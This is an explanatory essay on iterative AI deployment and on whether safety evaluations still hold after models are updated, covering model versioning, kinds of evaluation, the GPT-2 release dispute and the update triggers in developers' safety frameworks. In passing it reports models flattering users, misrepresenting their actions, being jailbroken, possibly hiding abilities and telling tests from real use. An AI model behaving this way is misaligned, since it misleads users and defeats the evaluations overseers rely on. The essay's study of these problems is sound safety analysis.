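# Iterative deployment and the carrying forward of safety evaluations when AI models are updated

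## Model updates and what a safety evaluation tests

Iterative deployment means releasing an AI system in stages and changing it as the developer learns from how people use it. A developer tests a new model, publishes the results and puts the model on sale. Afterwards it trains the model further, makes it cheaper to run, connects it to new tools or rewrites its instructions. Some of these changes get a fresh round of safety tests, some get a shorter round, and for the rest the developer relies on results from an earlier version. How far it can rely on them depends on what changed and what the earlier tests measured.

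### From base model to product

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. Strictly speaking, a network with different weights is a different model, even if the developer keeps the same name.

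Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), they present the network with very large amounts of data to produce a base model with general knowledge and abilities. This stage often takes the most computing power. Post-training then shapes the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's own process, which begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate a wide range of model answers that people or other AI models have written. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals rates the answers, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour, so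 one base model can yield many different assistants.

Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Testers can examine one checkpoint and the company can release another, as happened with some of the tests of OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, states that since January 2025 improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and longer initial training. This is a reason to be cautious about treating an update as minor because it doesn't include a new base model.

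### One name, several sets of weights

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, went through five major updates in ChatGPT within its first year, each with new post-training. Users of the app see less of this than programmers who use OpenAI's software interface (the API), where OpenAI lists three dated versions, from May, August and November 2024. The name "gpt-4o" points to the August version, although the November one is newer. Another name, "chatgpt-4o-latest", pointed to whatever version ChatGPT was using at the time. So two people could both truthfully say they had tested GPT-4o even if they had tested different weights.

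The dated versions are snapshots, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* page says let a customer "lock in a specific version of the model". The other kind of name is an alias, which the developer can redirect to another version. Google uses both for its Gemini models. A "stable" name points to one model that usually does not change, while Google replaces the model behind a "latest" name at every new release, with two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI redirected its current alias, "chat-latest", in August, October and November 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

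The format of a model name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or refers to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias on the company's API, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same format, is a snapshot with fixed weights and configuration.

A name can also cover several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that decides which of them handles a request, with smaller versions of both models for users who have reached their usage limits. OpenAI trains the router continuously on data such as how often users switch models by hand. The system card's figures for older models still in service, such as o3, come from the latest versions of those models, so they may differ slightly from the figures OpenAI published at launch.

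### What can change after the test

An incremental update is a new version built on the same base model. The table lists the usual ways of making one. It also includes changes to filters and access, which alter what surrounds the model but not the model itself.

| Change | What the developer does | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| New post-training | Trains an existing version further, or post-trains the base model again with a new recipe | The base model as starting point. Any weight of the released version may move |
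| Distillation | Trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one | The larger model. The smaller one has weights of its own |
| Quantization | Stores each weight with less numerical precision, to save memory and cost | The network's structure and its training. Most weights shift a little |
| System prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions that precede each conversation | All weights |
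| Tools and scaffolding | Adds web search, memory or code execution, or alters the software that passes tasks to the model and carries out its actions | All weights |
| Thinking time | Raises or lowers the amount of reasoning the model produces before it answers | All weights, the instructions and the tools |
| Filters | Alters the classifiers and monitors that screen requests and answers | The model and its instructions |
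| Access conditions | Alters who may use the system, and for what | The model. Often the whole system, apart from its users |

Only the first three rows produce new weights, but the others also matter, and some happen often. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on two settings and mistakenly reduced it on a third, "Extended". The company restored that setting on 4 February, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. For more than three weeks, customers who chose extended reasoning got less of it from a model whose name had not changed. By contrast, o3-pro, which OpenAI released in June 2025, is o3 with more thinking time, and it outperformed o3 on the company's tests in mathematics, science and coding.

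System prompts are the easiest thing to change. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 document, a system prompt has a more limited effect on outputs than post-training does. Tools can change too. In November 2026 OpenAI offered several existing models with software tailored to clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources for web searches. Memory belongs in the same row of the table. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that when ChatGPT recalls a user's name, the software looks the name up and places it in the text the model reads, and the weights stay the same.

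A provider can change its filters without telling customers. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model name but reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rule that picks each next word from the model's probabilities), and warns that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Who gets access to a model depends more on policy than on engineering. Since August 2026, OpenAI has run a programme that gives approved security professionals general-purpose models for defensive work and, with a separate approval, models trained specially for tasks such as penetration testing.

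Software errors can also affect what an evaluation measures. Three days after the release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding error that had degraded both models' understanding of pictures. The error affected any evaluation of the models' visual skills during those three days, and OpenAI recommended that customers who work with images rerun their evaluations.

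### Three kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers draw out its abilities as fully as they can, a process called elicitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends matching elicitation to the threat, so that testers look for the score a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable effort of fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation. The paper also recommends testing models without the safety measures that suppress their abilities, because a model that declines every question about pathogens will score near zero on a virology test even if it knows a lot about virology. A capability result therefore mainly describes the weights and what somebody could get out of them, though it also depends on the tools and effort that went into the test.

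A behaviour evaluation measures what a model tends to do, in ordinary use or under provocation. The GPT-5 document includes several. To measure sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users, OpenAI scored each model's replies to a fixed set of conversations resembling real ones. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model 0.052, where lower is better. In real traffic, OpenAI found sycophantic replies 69 per cent rarer among free users and 75 per cent rarer among paying ones. To measure deception, it disabled the model's browsing tools and counted how often the model misrepresented what it had done. The rate was 0.61 for o3 and 0.11 for GPT-5's reasoning model. These results describe the weights under a particular system prompt and settings, on a particular selection of conversations.

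*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ideas from psychological measurement to describe a further difference between capabilities and propensities, its term for tendencies to behave in some way. More of a capability is always better for performance, but both too much and too little of a propensity can do harm. For example, an assistant is bad if it never contradicts its user or if it contradicts everything. If a behaviour score changes after an update, knowing whether it rose or fell may therefore not be enough to tell whether the behaviour has improved.

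A safeguard evaluation measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring prevent misuse. One common method takes a request that the model would normally refuse and adds a jailbreak, which is wording known to get round refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's reasoning model gave a safe answer to 99.5 per cent of such prompts about non-violent crime, and the fast model to 93.4 per cent. This method tests the refusals trained into the model's weights. A fuller evaluation also attacks the classifiers and monitoring around the model, so its result applies to the whole system as it was on the day of the test and can go out of date even if the weights don't change.

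### Why a capability result is a lower bound

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not find the way to bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Let $s(w,e)$ be the score that a model with weights $w$ gets with elicitation method $e$, a combination of prompts, tools, extra training and thinking time. The model's full capability is its best score over all methods, $C(w)=\max_e s(w,e)$. Testers can try only a limited set of methods $T$, so they measure $M(w)=\max_{e\in T} s(w,e)$. Ignoring sampling error, $M(w)\le C(w)$, and nobody knows the size of the gap.

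A developer that wants to release a model without special protections needs to show that $C(w)$ lies below some danger level $L$, but the test shows only that $M(w)$ does. The developer therefore has to assume that the gap between them is small. According to the Google DeepMind paper, there is no clear point at which testers have tried hard enough, since there will always be some way of improving the score. The paper also describes the risk that someone discovers a new technique after release, revealing that the model was released without sufficient safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has studied how much post-training enhancements add to scores, so that testers can at least roughly predict the gap.

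The assumption is weaker still if the model may hide its abilities. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that a model with a given ability can behave exactly like one without it, so a safety argument based on behaviour alone has to assume that the model is cooperating. This theorem shows what is possible and does not establish that any current model does this. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

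### Reusing a result

A system card is a developer's report on the safety testing of a model at release. OpenAI writes them for "big new launches", so an incremental update may well not have its own. The developer can fully re-evaluate such an update, carry forward earlier results, or do some of each. Full re-evaluation means repeating the whole set of safety tests on the new version, including expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to make the model misbehave) and assessment by outsiders. Carrying forward means treating a result from one version as evidence about a later version that did not get the same test.

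The GPT-5 document contains a clear example of safety results being carried forward. OpenAI sells a "pro" setting in which the reasoning model follows several lines of reasoning in parallel. This setting uses the same weights as the ordinary one and differs only in computation. OpenAI judged its safety results for the ordinary setting to be "strong proxies" for the pro setting and did not rerun the evaluations.

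If an update changes the weights from $w$ to $w'$, the developer has to assume not only that the original test came close to $C(w)$ but also that $C(w')$ is not much higher. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A government institute that tests a frozen model is testing the model people will use, and its report remains valid until the next update, when, on this account, somebody evaluates the model again. Carrying forward replaces some or all of that new evaluation with an argument that the earlier results still apply.

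### An example

Suppose a company tests a chatbot in March. Its experts get the model to complete 20 per cent of a set of laboratory-planning tasks, with its refusals trained away and the best prompts they can devise. The company's policy requires stronger protections at 50 per cent, so the model has 30 points of headroom, the distance between the measured result and the level at which the decision would change. The testers also find flattery in 5 per cent of their trial conversations, and 2 of 100 known jailbreaks get past the refusals and filters. The company reports all of these results in a system card.

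In May the company post-trains the model again to make its answers sound warmer. The base model, filters, tools and product name stay the same. The policy's only trigger, meaning a condition stated in advance that makes a new evaluation compulsory, is a new base model. The company therefore reruns a short automated check for forbidden content and releases the update.

In June, a hospital considering buying access reads the system card and asks whether the March results still hold. The March model is the fully evaluated reference version, with which the company would have to compare the model it now sells. The company has no newer figures for the laboratory tasks, flattery or jailbreaks, so it will have to base its answer on what it knows about its May training.

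## Iterative deployment and the case against re-testing every update

The company in the example could tell the hospital that it updates its chatbot too often to repeat every test, that the May change was small, and that it watches how people use the product and fixes problems. This is roughly how someone might defend iterative deployment. OpenAI has published statements about the approach since 2019, and their emphasis has moved from releasing new models in stages to changing models that people already use.

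### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It released a much smaller version and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it released a larger version and called the approach "staged release", meaning the gradual release of a family of models to give people time to assess them, discuss what they meant for society and study the effects of each stage. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) also describes the time between releases as an opportunity to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

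| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of the model's text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights. The credibility scores come from a survey by Cornell University, one of four research institutions that studied GPT-2 in partnership with OpenAI. The number of parameters roughly doubled from May to August and again from August to November, but the score rose by 0.65 in August and only 0.19 in November. OpenAI wrote that the small November increase made it more inclined to release the full model. Parameter counts would not have revealed this difference, which OpenAI knew about because Cornell had shown people text from successive versions.

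In August OpenAI expected to release the full model within a few months, but warned that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version could change this. OpenAI could not recall a model that people had already downloaded, so it could respond to such problems only by holding back the next version. By November it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

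### From stages to continuous change

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering its models through the API. Customers sent requests to a model on OpenAI's computers, so the company could watch for misuse, block users and change the model after release.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the company's first two years of iterative deployment. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation and malware, but the hundreds of people it stopped were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. It had also limited the length of the text GPT-3 could generate, to make disinformation harder to produce, but a pilot study then found that the limit had little effect on violations of its policies.

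The post, an early account of how OpenAI learns from deployment, calls the approach "continuous iteration" and includes risk analysis before deployment as part of it. Its example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow users' intentions, which was an incremental update in today's sense. OpenAI checked InstructGPT for "any safety degradations" before releasing it, first to a small group of users.

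When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it described the release as the latest step in its "iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems". It gave its main reasons for this approach in two statements from 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It argues that releasing successively more powerful systems gives people and institutions time to adapt and to put regulation in place, and that learning from weaker systems leaves fewer situations with only one chance to get things right. *Our approach to AI safety* adds that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and describes releasing systems to a steadily broadening group of people while continuously improving them.

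These reasons support different practices. Society gets time to adapt if a developer leaves time between systems, whereas continuous improvement means changing a system while people use it. A hospital that has spent six months learning where a chatbot makes mistakes has little time to adapt if the developer replaces the model in the seventh month. In 2019, each version of GPT-2 stayed the same after release, and researchers could study it for months before OpenAI decided on the next. If a model changes every few weeks, outsiders may still be studying one version when the next arrives.

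OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) combines these reasons into a single principle, that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In July 2026, OpenAI used the term "iterative deployment" more narrowly in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which concerns a model that can work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of its own staff monitored access to the model, saw failures that its evaluations had not captured, and paused access. It then built new evaluations from those failures, strengthened the model and its safeguards, tested the result and restored limited access. This process is closer to the staged release of 2019 than to routine updates to a product used by the public.

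### The dispute over GPT-2

The March 2025 post also reinterpreted the events of 2019. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. A developer who expects a leap can only practise for it, by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said it had taken this approach with GPT-2.

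Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected publicly. He had co-written the GPT-2 announcement and the 2022 post on lessons from deployment, so he was not opposed to learning from use. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He said that none of the caution had been based on a belief in a sudden leap to AGI. He was more worried about the burden of proof he saw in the passage, under which concerns count as alarmist and "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them".

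The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage on the history. In its announcement, OpenAI justified its caution by citing the risk of fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam, and did not mention a leap to AGI. His claim of complete consistency is a little too strong, because MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI "revised its stance" in May 2019, from withholding the full model to staged release. But OpenAI had already released a small version in February and promised to review its strategy within six months, so the revision was modest.

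OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, so its side has to come from the post. The post has a point about the outcome, since nine months of staged release produced no strong evidence of misuse. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a related point that Jack Clark, another co-author of the GPT-2 announcement, made in 2024, when he was at Anthropic. Clark wrote that people have a poor record of predicting when AI risks will arrive and how severe they will be, which is a problem when they use those predictions to justify present policy.

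The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that GPT-2 looks harmless only in hindsight. In 2019 nobody knew what the full model would do in public, and releasing it in stages was a way to find out. This seems right to me, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger does not materialise.

In Mowshowitz's quotation of the GPT-2 passage, OpenAI "didn't release the model", while the current text reads "initially didn't release the model". OpenAI may have corrected the post after publication, but there is no confirmation that it did, or that any correction was linked to Brundage's complaint.

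The post does not state the rule about the burden of proof that Brundage feared. It promises assessments before and after deployment, and says that some models may be too risky for general release. It also warns that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. A developer that took this warning seriously would need a reason each time it relied on an old result.

### The argument step by step

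The posts do not contain a complete argument against re-testing every update. One can be put together from OpenAI's statements and the usual defence of frequent releases:

1. Developers update their models often.
2. Thorough safety tests are slow and costly.
3. Most updates change a model only a little.
4. Delaying an update also delays the fixes it contains.
5. Real use reveals problems that tests miss.
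6. Therefore the amount of testing should follow the size of the change.

### Frequent updates and slow tests

Updates are frequent. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, about one every ten weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduces the company's revised rules for severe risks, attributes the pace to advances in reasoning, which allow OpenAI to improve models "more frequently and sometimes without major new training runs". The post concludes that evaluations must scale too, and describes a growing set of automated tests alongside slower work by experts.

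A computer can quickly score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, but studies of people take months. From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 participants to test whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. They published the results in February 2026. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. No developer could repeat such a trial for every update at that pace, so developers have to carry some results of this kind forward to updated models.

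Publication dates somewhat exaggerate the problem, because a developer that runs its own trial can act on the results before anyone writes a paper. But the trial alone, at two to three months, is longer than the interval between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

OpenAI released GPT-4 more than six months after its training ended. Testing took at most that long, since the period also included work to make the model safer. If, as an extreme case, every update needed 26 weeks of evaluation and a developer finished a new update every ten weeks, two or three evaluations would be under way at any time. The developer could hire enough staff to keep releasing an update every ten weeks, but each one would reach users half a year after its training ended. Spending more can shorten automated tests, which many computers can run in parallel, but it does much less to shorten a study in which people spend weeks in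 a laboratory.

Outsiders know less about the financial cost of testing. OpenAI's post on the revised framework calls for evaluations that scale but doesn't give the cost of a full round, so nobody outside the company can compare that cost with the revenue from releasing a model sooner.

### Small changes and their exceptions

The claim that most updates change little is harder to assess, partly because an update that takes little effort may still have large effects. This counts against the claim if updates are frequent because developers can now improve a model without a major training run.

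Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a similar doubt in comments to Nolan. He thinks iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often, with minor changes each time, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one to the next. Mowshowitz thinks that GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and the research tool Deep Research may each have been a larger jump. These are impressions rather than measurements, and all five were prominent launches, so they reveal little about routine updates.

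Even if the claim is true, "most" may not be enough. Suppose that 5 per cent of updates make some safety-relevant behaviour substantially worse, and that these failures are independent of each other. If $p$ is that share and $n$ the number of updates, the chance that at least one of them is harmful is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a developer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging any given update safe, and the errors are independent, the chance of releasing at least one bad update is 23 per cent over five updates and 64 per cent over twenty. The 5 per cent is illustrative, but it shows how a developer could be right about nearly every update and still soon release a bad one.

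Using the claim that most updates are small to avoid tests is also circular, because it assumes that the update in question belongs to the harmless majority. The developer needs evidence about that particular update, and the claim is only information about other updates. With GPT-2, the evidence was a survey. A description of the training can also help if it establishes in advance that certain properties are unlikely to change.

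### The cost of delay

Waiting for test results delays fixes. If an update stops a model from giving dangerous medical advice, users of the old version keep receiving that advice until the tests are finished. Delaying an update that makes answers sound warmer does much less harm.

A simple comparison shows when a test is worth the wait. Let $q$ be the probability that the update has a serious fault which the test would catch, and $H$ the harm this fault would do if it reached users. The test takes $d$ weeks and costs $c$, and each week of delay loses a benefit $b$. Testing before release is better than releasing without a test if

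$$qH > bd + c.$$

As an invented example, let $H=1000$ and $b=5$ on a common scale. An automated check takes a fifth of a week, costs 1 and has a 1 per cent chance of catching a serious fault. Its expected benefit is 10 and its total cost, including delay, is 2, so the developer should run it. A full evaluation takes eight weeks, costs 20 and has a 2 per cent chance of catching a serious fault. Its expected benefit is 20 and its total cost is 60, so the short check is the better choice for this update.

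If the possible harm is ten times greater and everything else stays the same, the short check has an expected benefit of 100 and a cost of 2, while the full evaluation has an expected benefit of 200 and a cost of 60. The full evaluation now has the higher net benefit, 140 compared with 98, although the update is no larger. The right amount of testing therefore depends on what could go wrong as well as on the size of the change.

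By the same comparison, a developer may reasonably release an update before testing it if the old version is doing serious harm every day. In that case $b$ is so large that even a short delay for testing may do too much harm, and the developer can test the fix straight after releasing it. This exception covers only the fix. Developers often put several changes into one update, and an urgent repair does not justify releasing a new personality or skill untested alongside it.

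### What real use reveals

The best-supported claim is that real use reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI reported such problems with GPT-3 and again with its long-running model of 2026, after which it concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Both accounts come from OpenAI, but they include admissions that its tests and precautions had failed, which it had no obvious reason to invent.

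The 2026 post still calls tests before release essential. It also reports that when OpenAI improved the model's results on evaluations built from real incidents, the model behaved more safely in actual use. The post gives no figures for this, but if the finding is right, a good test can predict behaviour after release, and experience from deployment improves the tests.

Problems found in deployment can weaken the test results a developer carries forward. Suppose the chatbot company discovers in June that its model gives bad advice in very long conversations, which the March tests did not include. The March results are now weaker evidence about the March model, and weaker still about the May update. The more a developer learns from real use, the more often it will have tests that it never ran on earlier versions. Learning from deployment is therefore a reason to redo some testing, including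 on versions that passed the old tests.

Real use also reveals some problems better than others. Users soon report an irritating tone, but a person who gets help with a weapon has good reason not to report it. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations may do great damage the first time. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities and behaviours before developers have fully mitigated them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". That description fits an update released to every user of a consumer product at once better than it fits the 2026 case, in which OpenAI began with monitored use by its own staff.

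### Testing less and not testing

Together, these premises make a good case for testing in proportion to the change, as long as the amount of testing also reflects the possible harm. Repeating a laboratory trial because a developer has corrected a spelling mistake in the system prompt would waste time and money and take experts away from updates that need them.

Skipping the test is a different conclusion, which requires that a serious fault in this particular update be so unlikely, or the update so urgent, that even the smallest useful test is not worth running. None of the premises establishes this, because they describe updates in general. Frequent updates or expensive trials do not make a one-day comparison with the previous version impractical. In the example, the company did test for forbidden content, but that test could not detect a change in flattery, which is an obvious thing to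 look for after training a model to sound warmer.

The difference also determines who has to prove what, which was Brundage's main concern. Under proportionate testing, a developer that wants to skip a test has to explain why the old result still holds. If skipping is the default, critics have to show that an update is dangerous, usually without access to the training data or the pre-release version.

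Developers may accept proportionate testing in principle but object that anything beyond a short check is impractical. Sometimes they are right, because a study of people cannot be finished in a week. More often they mean that the test does not fit the budget or the release date, both of which they set themselves. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for more than six months and said at the time that it might sometimes need longer. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, says that a board committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Developers can also choose to shorten testing, as the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had done.

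Competition partly constrains this choice, because a company that waits two months may lose customers to one that does not. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In 2023 the company argued for effective governance at a global scale "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". Competition does make delay expensive for a single developer, but a rule that applied to all developers would reduce that expense, so competition is a weak reason to think that the tests cannot be done.

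Developers also have commercial motives for iterative deployment. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* observes that learning from products already on the market suits OpenAI's business. Mowshowitz goes further, calling iterative deployment "primarily a business case" for OpenAI and its competitors. He still thinks that releasing models is, for now, also good for safety, more or less by coincidence. If he is right, a developer needs some way to notice when releasing models stops being good for safety. He argues that iterative deployment is only worthwhile if the developer uses it partly to work out when to stop. OpenAI's plan for GPT-2 met that condition in August 2019, when the company named findings that could have kept it from releasing the full model.

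## How developers decide which updates need new evaluations

The chatbot company in the example had a single trigger for new evaluations, a new base model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set more detailed triggers in their frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on testing models for severe risks and responding to the results. All three started with numerical triggers but have since replaced the numbers with descriptions such as "significantly more capable", which leave more to the company's judgement.

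### Triggers based on compute

OpenAI's first policy of this kind was its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). In the introduction, OpenAI credited iterative deployment with helping it improve its safety procedures, but it did not offer that experience as a substitute for tests. It promised to run evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change" before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

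The document does not define effective compute. The term usually means the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. If $C$ is the physical computation and $A$ the efficiency of the method relative to some reference method, then

$$E = A \times C.$$

If a training method becomes twice as efficient, a model trained with the same amount of computation therefore has twice the effective compute. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses the same idea in a footnote, where tripling both computation and efficiency gives a ninefold "effective scaleup".

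This measure suits new base models better than updates. Suppose pre-training took 100 units of computation and a later round of post-training takes 2. The computation used has increased by 2 per cent. But if the updated model performs as well as one that would have needed 250 units under the old method, its effective compute is two and a half times what it was. The developer knows the first figure from its own records but can find the second only by testing the model. OpenAI did not specify which calculation it would use, though its broader promise to catch any non-trivial change would cover this update either way.

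One scenario in the document involves no new training. OpenAI's staff discover a much better prompting technique and therefore forecast that a model still in training will reach the highest risk level within six months. The company must then tighten security and cannot continue the training until it has put protections in place.

Anthropic used a more precise rule until February 2026. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff first did a preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if automated tests in risky subjects showed a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no better way to estimate the effect of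 those improvements. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, ordered a comprehensive assessment, which the officer could do at any time.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

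The intervals in these rules are easier to compare if they are all converted to months. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's footnote, it takes

$$t = 12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln 9}$$

months to grow by a factor of $k$. Doubling takes 3.8 months, a fourfold increase 7.6 and a sixfold increase 9.8. At that rate, which Anthropic gives only as an illustration, the calendar would have required a new evaluation before the compute trigger did at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The calendar also covers long series of small updates, which a developer might otherwise never test.

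Anthropic's rule also protected against such series by comparing each model with the last fully assessed one. Ten updates that each raise effective compute by 15 per cent together raise it about fourfold, but none would have met the compute condition if Anthropic had compared each model only with its immediate predecessor.

Fixed intervals have drawbacks too. Anthropic (2026) says on its web page of changes to the policy that it finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It says the extra days let its staff draw out the model's abilities better, and that it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. This is a fair reason, since a poor capability test can create false confidence, but the longer interval also doubled the time the company could rely on an old result.

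In the same review, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the safety buffer its policy then required, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic wrote that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. This is a weakness in any rule that sets intervals between tests, because a developer can safely wait until the next test only if the buffer is larger than the growth in the model's abilities in the meantime, and Anthropic could not measure that reliably.

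### OpenAI's rules since 2025

OpenAI dropped the compute trigger in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), released in April 2025. In May 2026, when it published a separate framework on its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026) called the April 2025 rules "the foundation" of its approach. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It does not appear to have published a version 3, so version 2 is the latest available.

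Version 2 covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it creates a new kind of route to such harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well.

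OpenAI uses two kinds of capability evaluation. Scalable Evaluations are automated tests of proxies for a dangerous ability, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Deep Dives are slower investigations that check whether the automated results are right. They can include red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. Every model the framework covers must undergo Scalable Evaluations, while Deep Dives are usually optional.

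Section 3.2 of the framework determines which models it covers. It applies to any "new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. This report describes the protections against a particular danger and the evidence that they work. OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally;
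- any system that can act with some independence and substantially extends the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use it;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing them to fine-tune it, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply;
- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

Footnote 6 qualifies the last example. If OpenAI has determined that a model does not cross a High threshold, versions that it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from that model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. "Safety measures" could mean tests, safeguards or both, but it most naturally includes tests, since the footnote is in the section on which models OpenAI tests.

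In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the framework covers a model. It also makes recommendations on safeguards and release to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, praises the clearer account of how evaluations and safeguards fit together, but objects that OpenAI rarely states how certain it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The rules on updates have a similar problem. OpenAI gives no number for a "plausible chance" or a "significant" increase, so an outsider could rarely show that the company had broken these rules.

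### One update under OpenAI's rules

Suppose the chatbot company had adopted OpenAI's framework before making its model sound warmer in May. The March model completed 20 per cent of the laboratory tasks, and the company treats 50 per cent as the sign of a possible High capability. The decision would go roughly as follows:

1. The company checks whether the framework covers the update. It has not built a new frontier model or changed how people can use the old one, so only the example about incremental updates could apply.
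2. It considers whether capability has increased unexpectedly. The training was about tone, so it expects no increase, and the framework does not require a test at this stage.
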